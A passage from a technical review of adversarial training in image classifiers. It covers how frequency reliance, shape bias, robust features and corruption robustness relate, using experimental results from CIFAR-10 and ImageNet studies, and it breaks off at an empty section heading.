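$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,w^\top(x+\delta) \;=\; y\,w^\top x \;-\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

If the attacker in the example could move both features by 1 at the same time, putting any weight on the high-frequency feature would lower accuracy under attack. The most robust classifier would ignore that feature and score 84.1% under attack. The best linear classifier therefore depends on the attack. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) matches each of three norms (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1) with the training procedure that finds the most robust linear classifier for it.

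In practice, ℓ∞ budgets limit the change to each pixel rather than to each grating, and Parseval's theorem doesn't apply to them. This makes little difference for patterns that cover the whole picture, because the ℓ∞ penalty on a fine grating is within about 11% of the penalty on a coarse one with the same ℓ2 norm. The penalty depends much more on how many pixels a pattern covers. If a pattern has an ℓ2 norm of 1 and equal weights on k pixels, its ℓ∞ penalty is ε√k. In a 224 × 224 greyscale picture, that is 224ε for a pattern covering the whole picture and 16ε for one covering a 16 × 16 patch, while the ℓ2 penalty is ε for both.

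Attacks with an ℓ∞ budget should therefore do relatively little damage to small local patterns, which can't contain very low frequencies. This might help explain why the ℓ∞-trained ResNets that Gavrikov and colleagues tested did better than the ℓ2-trained ones on high-pass images, although nobody appears to have tested the connection.

An ℓ∞ attack also mixes frequencies. Maiya and colleagues point out that taking the sign of the gradient turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content. The sign of a sine wave, for example, is a square wave, which has about 19% of its energy at frequencies above the original. High frequencies in an ℓ∞ perturbation therefore do not always mean that the network relies on them.

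### Robust and non-robust features

The two-feature example illustrates a more general theory. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn non-robust features, which predict the class well until a small perturbation reverses them. Robust features still predict the class after the perturbation. In the example, the low-frequency feature is robust because the average product of the label and the feature stays positive under attack, falling from 2 to 1. The high-frequency feature is non-robust because the same average falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

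According to a summary in *Ignition Phase* (2025), non-robust features are often meaningless or invisible to people. The summary also credits Tsipras and colleagues with a theoretical account of the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. The example has that trade-off too, because the most robust classifier gives up some of its most reliable evidence.

Ilyas and colleagues supported their theory with two altered datasets, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes and re-examines. One was meant to contain only robust features. The other consisted of adversarial examples labelled with the attack's target class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Networks trained on either dataset learned to classify ordinary pictures, which suggests that the tiny changes in the mislabelled pictures contained real information about the classes.

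In the re-examination, ordinary training on the robust dataset gave only 2.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Supplying robust features was therefore far from enough to make a network robust. The paper also argues that some adversarial examples exploit flaws in the network's decision boundary rather than non-robust features.

Yin and colleagues' ImageNet network reached about 50% accuracy from nearly invisible high-frequency detail, and they thought non-robust features were probably related to this detail. They also suggested that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, since natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. But a feature's frequency doesn't determine whether it is robust. An attacker can reverse a faint, broad change in brightness even though it is low-frequency, and bold, narrow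 stripes can survive an attack despite being high-frequency.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The paper hypothesises that a network would drop non-robust features because attacks can flip them, with every flip adding to the loss, and because they interfere more with other features than the retained ones do.

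A related approach studies how networks learn features when trained on artificial data made of patches. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) credits Li and Li (2025) with using it to explain how adversarial training learns robust features. Such theories can explain why adversarial training favours robust features, but to predict a preference for low frequencies or shape, they need a further assumption about which features of real photographs are robust.

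### Do robust networks follow the data?

If adversarial training simply favours strong class differences, it should favour high frequencies whenever those differences are in the high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) tested this almost directly in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They measured a network's margin in different frequency bands, where the margin is the smallest ℓ2 change within a band that alters the network's answer. A small margin means the network is sensitive to that band.

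Standard networks trained on ImageNet and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were more even. New networks trained on the same pictures with low and high frequencies swapped showed the reverse pattern on MNIST and ImageNet. The swapped pictures look nothing like the originals, but ResNet-50 still reached 68.1% accuracy on the swapped ImageNet, against 76.2% on the ordinary version, so the architecture does not force a network to use low frequencies.

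When the team applied the same swap to MNIST and CIFAR-10 before adversarial training, the robust networks' margins flipped along with the data. During training, attacks on swapped CIFAR-10 images had most of their energy at high frequencies, while attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images had most of it at low frequencies. The attacker's limits were equivalent in both cases because the team applied them to the unswapped form of each image. This is good evidence that adversarial training follows the structure of the data and has no built-in preference for low frequencies.

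Other results from the study are harder to fit to the simple argument. Throughout adversarial training on ordinary CIFAR-10, the attacks had hardly any high-frequency energy, yet the network's margins grew most at high frequencies. Part of this is expected, because an attack concentrates on the features that the network weights heavily. In the two-feature example, the attack on the best clean classifier puts 99.8% of its energy into the high-frequency feature, but the attack on the most robust one puts only 24% there. A network that has stopped relying on high frequencies should therefore face low-frequency attacks. It is less clear why the network stopped relying on high frequencies if the attacks rarely used them.

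Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that moving training pictures slightly in one direction can keep a network from using another direction. They showed this with artificial data that a network could classify in two ways. The classes sat at +s and −s along one direction and alternated in widely spaced bands along another. When s was below 0.2, the network used the bands and hardly used the first direction. When s passed 0.5, the network abruptly switched to the first direction. Small low-frequency perturbations could in principle trigger a similar switch away from high frequencies, but the experiment doesn't show that this happens with photographs.

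On ImageNet, the standard ResNet-50's margins in the highest frequencies were already much larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training. An attacker limited to one of those bands could not have reversed anything, yet this was again where the margins grew most. The bands were narrow, though, and a real attacker can use all of them together. For a linear classifier, the margin within a set of frequencies S is

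$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|P_S w\|_2}$$

where P_S w is the part of the weights that lies in S. If 100 separate bands had equal weight, the margin across all of them together would be a tenth of the margin in each. Large margins in single bands don't prove that the high frequencies as a whole are safe from attack.

The width of the bands may also explain some apparent contradictions. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that low-frequency attacks on CLIP needed an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks with 2/255. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) also found that high-frequency attacks succeed with smaller perturbations. Both results support the idea that high frequencies are easier to attack, and seem to conflict with the ImageNet margins. But a broad high-frequency range gives an attacker far more gratings to use than a narrow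 band does, and the studies also used different networks and norms.

### ImageNet fits the argument less well

The two-feature example assumes that a standard network relies mainly on fragile high frequencies. This is roughly true of networks trained on CIFAR-10, but Maiya and colleagues found that their standard ImageNet networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies.

Maiya and colleagues also changed the attacks used in training, giving more of the perturbation to either the lower or the upper half of the spectrum. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, shifting the perturbation toward low frequencies generally made the networks more robust and less accurate on clean pictures, although robustness on ImageNet dropped steeply when low frequencies received 90% of the weight. This is the opposite of what we would expect if robustness came mainly from giving up fragile high-frequency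 features, since training against high-frequency perturbations should then produce most of the robustness. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first as the perturbation shifted toward low frequencies and then fell sharply, which they attribute to the importance of high frequencies in that dataset.

In a related experiment, training that favoured low-frequency perturbations behaved most like ordinary adversarial training. Training that favoured high-frequency perturbations gave better clean accuracy on every dataset except CIFAR-10. So on ImageNet, much of what adversarial training changes seems to be in the low and middle frequencies. It could still be suppressing weak features there, as the general theory predicts, but the change would not be a simple move from high to low frequencies.

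### From low frequencies to shape

Gavrikov and colleagues give the most explicit account of how a change in frequency could change shape bias. They compared the frequency spectrum of each set of altered images in the model-vs-human benchmark with that of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same classes. The cue-conflict images had a similar spectrum to the photographs, so their overall mix of frequencies should not be unusual for a robust network.

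In their explanation, texture is local and has mostly middle and high frequencies, while a picture can't represent an object's overall shape without low frequencies. Standard networks favour the higher frequencies, so they classify by texture. Adversarial training makes them less sensitive to those frequencies, so shape has more influence on their answers.

This would explain why shape bias rises with the budget, and why it can rise even when a network gets no better at recognising shapes. Gavrikov and colleagues present it as an intuition rather than a complete explanation. They note, for example, that adversarial training improved convolutional networks' accuracy on stylized images but reduced a transformer's.

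The comparison of spectra can't show which frequencies carry shape and which carry texture, because it adds up the energy at each frequency and discards phase. Two pictures can have the same spectrum and different shapes.

Texture and shape also overlap in frequency, since textures can be coarse and outlines sharp. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* describes networks that take low-frequency shortcuts even in tasks where texture identifies the class. It leaves open which frequencies define which levels of texture, so a network that favours low frequencies could still be using coarse texture.

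Krishnamachari and colleagues partly tested whether sensitivity to low frequencies makes a network depend on layout. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that confined the networks' sensitivity to a chosen frequency range, then shuffled patches of the test images.

| Training | Unshuffled | 2 × 2 shuffle | 3 × 3 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 66.5% | 45.8% |
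| Sensitive mainly to low frequencies | 87.1% | 43.2% | 30.6% |
| Sensitive mainly to middle frequencies | 90.6% | 46.8% | 33.1% |
| Sensitive mainly to high frequencies | 93.5% | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| Sensitive to a wide range of frequencies | 87.9% | 46.8% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget of 1 | 81.6% | 45.2% | 35.0% |

Shuffling reduced the low-frequency network's accuracy far more than the standard network's, as Krishnamachari and colleagues expected of a network that uses global structure. But the networks sensitive to middle frequencies or to a wide range of frequencies lost almost as much accuracy as the low-frequency one, so the effect isn't specific to low frequencies. Shuffling disrupts contours as well as layout, so the losses don't show that any of these networks used the layout.

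The ImageNet results are a bigger problem for the frequency account. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 roughly triples ResNet-50's shape bias but hardly changes its accuracy on low-pass images. This leaves room for other explanations but doesn't refute the frequency account, since a modest shift in frequency use could still change which of two competing cues the model follows.

Contrast may matter more than frequency. An object's outline often has a large change in brightness that a small perturbation can't erase, whereas the fine texture of fur or fabric may be faint enough to alter. If so, adversarial training would favour strong contours, including their high frequencies, and shape bias would rise without much improvement on blurred pictures. Robust networks would also keep using high-contrast textures, such as a zebra's stripes. Varying the texture's contrast in cue-conflict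 images without changing its frequencies would help separate the two explanations.

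## Does removing high frequencies produce the same shape bias without adversarial training?

Blurring the test images gives a standard network a strong shape bias without retraining. Training a network to favour low frequencies has less predictable effects. It can improve accuracy on noisy images, but it doesn't reliably protect against adversarial attacks, and most studies that tried it did not measure shape bias. Adversarial training changes frequency reliance, shape bias and robustness together, so only experiments that change one and measure the others can show which depends on which.

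### Blurring the test images

Wolff and colleagues tried to explain the behaviour of Imagen, an image generator that Jaini and colleagues turned into a classifier in 2023. It had a shape bias of 0.99 and an error consistency with people of 0.31, the highest reported until then. Jaini and colleagues suggested that these results came from learning to generate pictures, or from the noise used in that training. But Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes the high frequencies.

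To test whether shrinking images was enough, Wolff and colleagues used OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large transformer version of CLIP, without changing its weights. They blurred the images in the model-vs-human benchmark, or shrank and re-enlarged them, before the network classified them.

| | Shape bias | Error consistency | Accuracy on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 71% |
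| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.60 | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred (σ = 2.5 pixels) | 0.96 | 0.37 | 72% |

The strength of a Gaussian blur depends on σ, which sets the width of the area it averages over. In a picture n pixels wide, it multiplies the amplitude of a grating at f cycles per image by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}{n^2}\right).$$

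With a σ of 2.5 and a picture 224 pixels wide, a grating at 5 cycles keeps 94% of its amplitude, one at 17 cycles keeps about half, and one at 50 cycles keeps 0.2%.

Shape bias rose steadily as the blur got stronger, and the same happened in almost every other network the team tested. With a σ of 3, a standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80, compared with 0.738 for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but it shows that a network can reach a shape bias in this range without learning anything new.

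This result provides the missing evidence for the frequency account of shape bias. At least in cue-conflict images, removing the high frequencies weakened the textures much more than the shapes. The networks must also have already been able to use those shapes, although they followed texture when both cues were available.

Some of the rise in shape bias could still come from fewer texture answers rather than more shape answers. Wolff and colleagues report accuracy across all 17 image sets, but not shape accuracy on the cue-conflict images. Overall accuracy fell by only six points, though, so the blurred network wasn't just guessing.

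Blurring removes information from the image, while an adversarially trained model receives the whole image and has learned to weigh that information differently. The experiment therefore shows that removing high frequencies can produce a strong shape bias, but not that adversarially trained models acquire theirs this way.

### Why does a moderate blur match people best?

Error consistency peaked at moderate blur and then fell, even though shape bias kept rising. Past the peak, the network presumably began to misclassify images that people could still recognise.

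Error consistency peaked at the level of blur that lowered the network's accuracy to the human level. This is partly because unequal accuracy limits error consistency. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on the benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and that this maximum approaches zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%.

But the drop in accuracy doesn't explain the gain by itself. If the overall accuracies of 72% and 78% applied to the same set of pictures, two observers could still reach a κ of about 0.84, so the gap in accuracy doesn't explain why the unblurred network reached only 0.28. Extra errors scattered at random would have lowered κ. The blur must have changed which pictures the network got wrong, so that its errors matched people's better.

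Wolff and colleagues think the blur works because it imitates early human vision. The eye's optics and early neural processing weaken fine detail before it reaches the visual cortex. This loss is measured by contrast sensitivity, which is 1 divided by the lowest contrast at which a person can detect a grating. With unlimited viewing time, people are most sensitive to middle frequencies, but the peak moves toward lower frequencies as viewing time shortens. Participants in the benchmark saw each picture for only 200 ms.

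The team used a 1979 model of contrast sensitivity to calculate the sensitivity curve for a 200 ms presentation, then compared it with Gaussian filters of different widths. The best-fitting filter had a σ of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that gave the highest error consistency. Using the sensitivity curve itself as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365, almost as high.

The match is suggestive but not conclusive. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the fit gives those frequencies much more weight, and a poor match at high frequencies would hardly affect it. Contrast sensitivity is also measured with barely visible gratings, while many outlines in a photograph have far more contrast.

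A different test supports the same conclusion. Wolff and colleagues used optimisation to find how much of each frequency to keep for the highest error consistency. The result was a low-pass filter with an error consistency of 0.38. This is 0.01 higher than with a simple blur, but the gain may come from overfitting because they fitted and tested the filter on the same pictures. High-pass filters made both accuracy and error consistency much worse.

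Training on blurred images doesn't have the same effect. Wolff and colleagues cite blur-trained networks whose error consistency stayed well below 0.2. They suggest that such training teaches a network to cope with blur, which changes the errors it makes.

### Training networks to prefer low frequencies

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues asked whether a preference for low frequencies could explain robustness in general in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (2023). They first trained a ResNet-18 on greyscale CIFAR-10 images while encouraging its internal responses to resemble those of mouse visual cortex. The average size of the smallest successful ℓ∞ attack rose from 1.34 to 3.09 brightness steps. Accuracy on corrupted images also improved, most of all on images with added noise.

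To measure which frequencies each network relied on, they made hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another from a different class. As the dividing frequency rises, the first picture contributes more to the hybrid. The standard network was equally likely to choose either class when the dividing frequency was about 8.4 cycles per image, compared with 5.9 for the brain-regularised network. The brain-regularised network therefore needed less of the low-frequency picture to choose that picture's class.

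Li and colleagues then compared 17 networks on colour CIFAR-10 images, including six standard and seven adversarially trained ones. All the robust networks relied on lower frequencies than the standard ones. The attacks on networks that took larger attacks to fool also tended to have more of their energy at low frequencies.

That correlation can't show what causes what, but one of the networks was a real intervention. It was a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way, with a fixed blur in front of it that lowered its clean accuracy to about 90%. It resisted both attacks and corruptions better than the standard networks. The blur also weakens any high-frequency perturbation before it reaches the network, because the input gradient passes through the same filter:

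$$\nabla_x L(f(Bx)) = B^\top \nabla_z L(f(z))\big|_{z=Bx}$$

Here f is the network, B is the blur and z is the blurred picture. The blur itself forces attacks on this network toward low frequencies, so the concentration of attacks there is not independent evidence of what the network learned.

Increasing the blur improved accuracy on corrupted pictures only up to a point. Most networks, except those trained specifically against corruptions, fell close to the curve traced by networks with increasing blur. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training therefore affects corruption accuracy much as a suitable blur would. Li and colleagues studied frequency preference rather than shape bias, so their results can't show whether shape bias also rose.

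Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, changed the network's sensitivity directly, without filtering the pictures. They took the Fourier transform of the input gradient (which they call the Jacobian) and calculated a low-frequency score. In one dimension it is

$$B_{\text{low}} = \prod_{i=1}^{l} M_i^{\alpha_i}$$

where M₁ is the gradient's magnitude at the lowest frequency, M_l is its magnitude at the highest, and the exponents α fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. If the magnitudes at three frequencies are 8, 4 and 2, the score is 8 × 1 × ½ = 4. Doubling all three leaves it at 4, so the score measures the balance between frequencies and ignores the overall size of the gradient. During training, a penalty of −log B_low rewards the network for shifting its sensitivity toward low frequencies.

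The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained networks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Fog | Gaussian noise | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 86.2% | 48.7% | 0% |
| Standard, with penalty | 93.1% | 86.6% | 54.3% | 0% |
| One-step adversarial | 84.8% | 63.0% | 69.4% | 0.01% |
| One-step adversarial, with penalty | 79.9% | 56.6% | 76.6% | 46.3% |
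| PGD adversarial | 79.3% | 56.4% | 75.2% | 49.6% |

On its own, the penalty lowered the average corruption error by about 4%, mostly by improving accuracy on noise and other high-frequency corruptions. It gave no protection against PGD attacks.

The penalty appears much more effective when combined with one-step adversarial training, but it may have helped mainly by preventing that training from failing. The one-step network resisted the attack it had trained against (85.1%) but had almost no resistance to PGD, so its training had clearly failed. GradAlign, another remedy for one-step training, raised accuracy under PGD to 47.0%, about as much as the frequency penalty did. The combination worked less well on SVHN, where it reached 19.6% under PGD, with wide variation between runs, compared with 56.8% for PGD training.

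Adding the penalty to one-step training raised accuracy under PGD by 46 points, but it also raised the average corruption error, because the drop in accuracy on fog, contrast and similar corruptions outweighed the gain on noise. Chan and colleagues did not test shape bias.

Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, tested a weaker intervention. They trained the first three layers of a ResNet-18 to respond similarly to a CIFAR-10 picture and a low-pass filtered copy. Average accuracy on corrupted pictures barely changed, rising from 68.3% to 68.6%. Accuracy rose by two points on blurred pictures and fell by two on noisy ones. Nearly all of the loss on noisy pictures came from impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels to extreme values. Despite the paper's title, Ranabhat and colleagues assumed that the change would promote shape bias and left measuring it for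 future work.

### A developmental visual diet

Infants see poorly at first, and several teams have asked whether networks would benefit from a similar start. The simplest approach, training on blurred pictures first and sharp ones later, may not have a lasting effect. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* (2021), networks trained this way did no better on the most heavily filtered pictures than networks trained only on unfiltered ones. Networks that saw both filtered and sharp pictures throughout training beat people by about 10%. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023) found that mixed training lets a network recognise objects over a broader range of frequencies, which is different from making it prefer low ones.

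In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated three changes in human vision between birth and age 25. During training, the pictures became sharper, gained colour and showed fainter contrasts. To simulate poor contrast sensitivity, the team took each picture's Fourier transform and removed every component whose power was below a threshold, which they lowered as the network "aged". They tested the network on ordinary, sharp pictures.

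A ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million pictures had a shape bias of 0.34 with ordinary training and 0.83 with a balanced version of the diet, though this version lowered accuracy by about four points. A milder version of the diet reached 0.70 with slightly better accuracy than ordinary training. Shuffling the order of the simulated ages lowered the shape bias.

Lu and colleagues trained further networks with only some of the changes:

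| Changes included | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Sharpness only | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast only | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Blur alone had little effect, which is some evidence against the idea that shape bias comes simply from favouring low frequencies. The large effect of contrast is consistent with another explanation, that adversarial training favours strong contours because small perturbations can't erase them.

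But the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of contrast and frequency. Weak gratings in photographs are mostly high-frequency, so the contrast threshold also acts as a low-pass filter, although it spares strong high-frequency components such as those in a bold outline. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than sharpness, so networks spent longer with reduced contrast than with blur. A fairer test would have blur and contrast reduction remove equal amounts of information for equal lengths of training.

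Of these interventions, only the developmental diet raised shape bias, corruption robustness and adversarial robustness together. The balanced network was about twice as accurate as the standard one on pictures severely degraded by noise, blur or bad weather. Its accuracy under the strongest PGD attack was 39%, compared with 11% for the standard network. Again, reduced contrast accounted for most of the improvement.

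However, that attack was very weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step and a sixteenth of the common training budget of 4/255. The study's adversarially trained networks did better against gradient-based attacks than the networks trained on the diet, which did as well or better on most ordinary degradations.

Lu and colleagues also used pictures in which a whole scene forms the shape of an object, such as a forest arranged to look like a cat. The standard ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of them. A network trained on stylized images named it in 14.3%, despite having a high shape bias, and the version of the diet with the strongest shape bias reached 36.2%. An adversarially trained network's internal responses still grouped these pictures mainly by scene, as the standard network's did, so its higher shape bias did not bring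 the same change as the diet.

### Does shape bias itself make a network robust?

Geirhos and colleagues found that training on stylized images raised both shape bias and accuracy on most distortions, which suggested that using shape made the network more robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by raising shape bias in another way. They trained a ResNet-18 on edge maps, and then on a mixture of edge maps and ordinary photographs. An edge map is a black-and-white drawing of the contours in a photograph, which keeps shape and removes texture entirely.

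All the networks learned 20 ImageNet classes. Some also used style randomisation, which replaces the average and spread of the network's internal responses to a photograph with random values to make texture a less reliable cue.

| Training | Shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images | Accuracy after a 4 × 4 shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 63 | 67.2% |
| Stylized images | 144 | 38.5% |
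| Edge maps | 155 | 34.1% |
| Edge maps with style randomisation | 193 | 28.4% |

The edge-trained networks gave the most shape answers, but they were not consistently better on corrupted pictures, whereas the network trained on stylized images was. Sharp edges contain a lot of high-frequency detail, so a network that relies on them could easily perform poorly on blurred pictures.

Mummadi and colleagues then tested the components of stylized training separately. Stylized edge maps, which contain painted textures but none from the original photograph, gave the strongest shape bias. An equal blend of these edge maps and the original photograph gave the best corruption robustness but a much weaker shape bias. They concluded that robustness comes from training on familiar pictures in many styles, and that shape bias is a by-product.

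Another of their results helps explain why shape bias is easy to change. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the parameters that scale and shift its normalized responses. Tuning these on stylized images raised shape bias considerably, and tuning them on corrupted images did the same for corruption robustness. The network had apparently already learned features useful for both, but these features had little influence on its output. The blur experiment suggests the same about shape, since it changed no weights.

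The study was small, with 20 classes and one architecture, but Gavrikov and Keuper reached a similar conclusion with 48 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. They compared shape bias and frequency preference with accuracy on four kinds of pictures: ordinary, corrupted or naturally difficult, artistic (such as sketches and cartoons), and adversarially attacked. They measured low-frequency preference as accuracy on low-pass filtered pictures divided by clean accuracy.

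Neither shape bias nor low-frequency preference predicted performance on all four tests. Networks with a stronger shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary pictures. Outside the adversarially trained group, shape bias was related only to accuracy on artistic versions of pictures. Across all 48 networks, low-frequency preference was related to resistance to attack but not meaningfully to the other tests. Networks with some ability to use high frequencies tended to do better on everything except attacks.

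Shape bias and low-frequency preference were moderately correlated (r = 0.66), with clear exceptions. A network trained on stylized images had a shape bias of 0.81 and a low-frequency score of 0.56. The standard network had a higher low-frequency score, 0.63, but a shape bias of only 0.21.

In the adversarially trained networks, by contrast, accuracy on artistic versions and resistance to attack both peaked at a shape bias of around 0.5. The position of the peak for attacks probably depends on the test, because the attack was small and a larger one might favour networks trained with larger budgets.

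### What this implies about adversarial training

The interventions changed different combinations of the three properties:

| Intervention | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred test pictures (Wolff and colleagues) | Rose | Fell | Not tested |
| Fixed blur before the network (Li and colleagues) | Not measured | Rose | Rose |
| Low-frequency penalty alone (Chan and colleagues) | Not measured | Rose slightly | Unchanged |
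| Low-pass matching (Ranabhat and colleagues) | Not measured | Barely changed | Not tested |
| Developmental diet (Lu and colleagues) | Rose | Rose | Rose against small attacks |
| Edge maps (Mummadi and colleagues) | Rose | No consistent gain | Not studied |
| Stylized images (Mummadi and colleagues) | Rose | Rose | Not studied |

These results count against a simple chain in which adversarial training makes a network favour low frequencies, favouring low frequencies makes it favour shape, and favouring shape makes it robust. The last step has the weakest support, because edge-map training raised shape bias without consistently improving corruption robustness, and no experiment here showed that raising shape bias alone improves resistance to attack.

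The idea that relying on low frequencies leads to shape bias is more plausible, because blurring the test images raises shape bias. But blurring the training images had only a small effect in the developmental study, and robust ImageNet networks are hardly better than standard ones at recognising low-pass filtered images.

The evidence fits a common cause better. Adversarial training penalises a network for depending on anything that a small perturbation can change, which in photographs includes a lot of faint, fine texture. Shape bias, lower sensitivity to high frequencies and resistance to attack could all follow from this penalty without causing one another. The penalty would also explain why shape bias rises with the perturbation budget used in training. Resistance to a small attack doesn't keep rising with that budget, partly because networks trained with the largest budgets are less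 accurate even on unperturbed pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper say their data can neither prove nor rule out a causal link.

Blurring the test images could help separate these explanations, but Wolff and colleagues' comparison didn't include any adversarially trained networks. If a robust model has a shape bias because it already ignores high frequencies, a moderate blur should barely change that bias. A large increase would mean that the model was still using high-frequency texture and that its shape bias had some other source.

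## Why do they still fail on corrupted images?

Robust models do better than standard ones on some corruptions and far worse on others. They tend to do better when a corruption scrambles fine detail, as glass blur does, and worse when it washes out the whole picture, as fog and low contrast do. Averages over many corruptions hide this difference, and two common ways of averaging can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

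### Higher average accuracy, worse corruption error

CIFAR-10-C is a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. Yin and colleagues tested a standard and a robust network on it. The table shows some of the results. Its last column is the robust network's error rate divided by the standard network's.

| Test pictures | Standard | Robust | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
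| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 3.41 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 2.73 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 2.55 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 1.30 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.6% | 1.07 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 81.8% | 0.61 |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 0.55 |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 0.46 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 1.08 |

Adversarial training raised mean accuracy by almost four points. But mean corruption error (mCE), the usual summary score, got worse, rising from 100 to 108. For a network f and a baseline network f₀, it is

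$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f_0)}$$

where E is the error rate on corruption k at strength s, and K is the number of corruptions. The baseline here is the standard network, so its own score is 100.

The two summaries conflict because mCE averages the ratios of the robust network's error rate to the standard network's. On brightness, the error rate rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.55. On speckle noise, it fell from 29.6% to 18.2%, a ratio of 0.61. The robust network gained 11 points of accuracy on speckle noise and lost 8 on brightness, so its average accuracy on the two was higher, but the average ratio is 1.58, which makes it look 58% worse. A ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so corruptions on which the standard network makes few errors can dominate the score. Without fog and brightness, the robust network's mCE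 would be about 84.

Neither summary separates a weakness to corruption from lower accuracy in general. The robust network was almost exactly as accurate on brightened pictures as on unaltered ones, so its bad brightness ratio comes from its lower accuracy on clean pictures. Fog is a real weakness, since it lowered the robust network's accuracy by 15 points and the standard network's by 6.

The small loss on contrast is unusual. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ford and colleagues, in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the strongest contrast reduction from 85.7% to 55.3%. Chan and colleagues found that accuracy averaged over all strengths fell from 75.1% to 41.2% for their PGD-trained network.

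### Fog and low contrast on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tested their three pairs of networks on ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. For each pair, they used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly before corruption. Each cell in the table shows the standard network's accuracy, then the robust network's.

| Corruption | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
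|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 35.1% → 44.9% | 58.3% → 38.8% | 56.9% → 48.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 10.8% → 56.0% | 56.4% → 26.6% | 45.7% → 33.6% |
| Glass blur | 22.5% → 42.9% | 22.4% → 42.8% | 24.9% → 50.9% |
| Defocus blur | 23.9% → 27.5% | 39.1% → 26.0% | 52.4% → 37.4% |
| Pixelation | 57.7% → 80.7% | 82.7% → 81.0% | 71.1% → 83.8% |
| Fog | 27.7% → 1.6% | 65.2% → 12.0% | 64.5% → 3.7% |
| Contrast | 18.1% → 1.9% | 79.0% → 22.3% | 61.5% → 3.4% |

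The robust ResNet-50 failed almost completely on fog and low contrast, and these two account for about nine tenths of its total loss. On the other 13 corruptions it averaged 54.9%, against 56.0% for the standard version. (The 15 separate results for the robust network average 48.1%, slightly below the 48.8% in the paper.)

Adversarial training improved AlexNet overall because the standard version was very bad at noise. About nine tenths of its gain came from the three noise corruptions, and it too collapsed on fog and contrast. GoogLeNet instead lost half its accuracy on noise. With only one copy of each network, it isn't clear whether the architectures caused this difference. Adversarial training on ImageNet doesn't reliably protect a network against random noise, although it does on CIFAR-10.

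The selection of photographs ensured that the robust networks could recognise the originals, so their failures need another explanation. They may have recognised many of the originals by a smaller margin, but that alone seems unlikely to have cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 100% to under 4%.

Other ImageNet results show the same weaknesses. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training could greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on fog and contrast. Universal adversarial training, in which the attacker must use one perturbation for many images, slightly raised average accuracy over an AlexNet baseline but severely reduced it on some corruptions.

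### Compared with people

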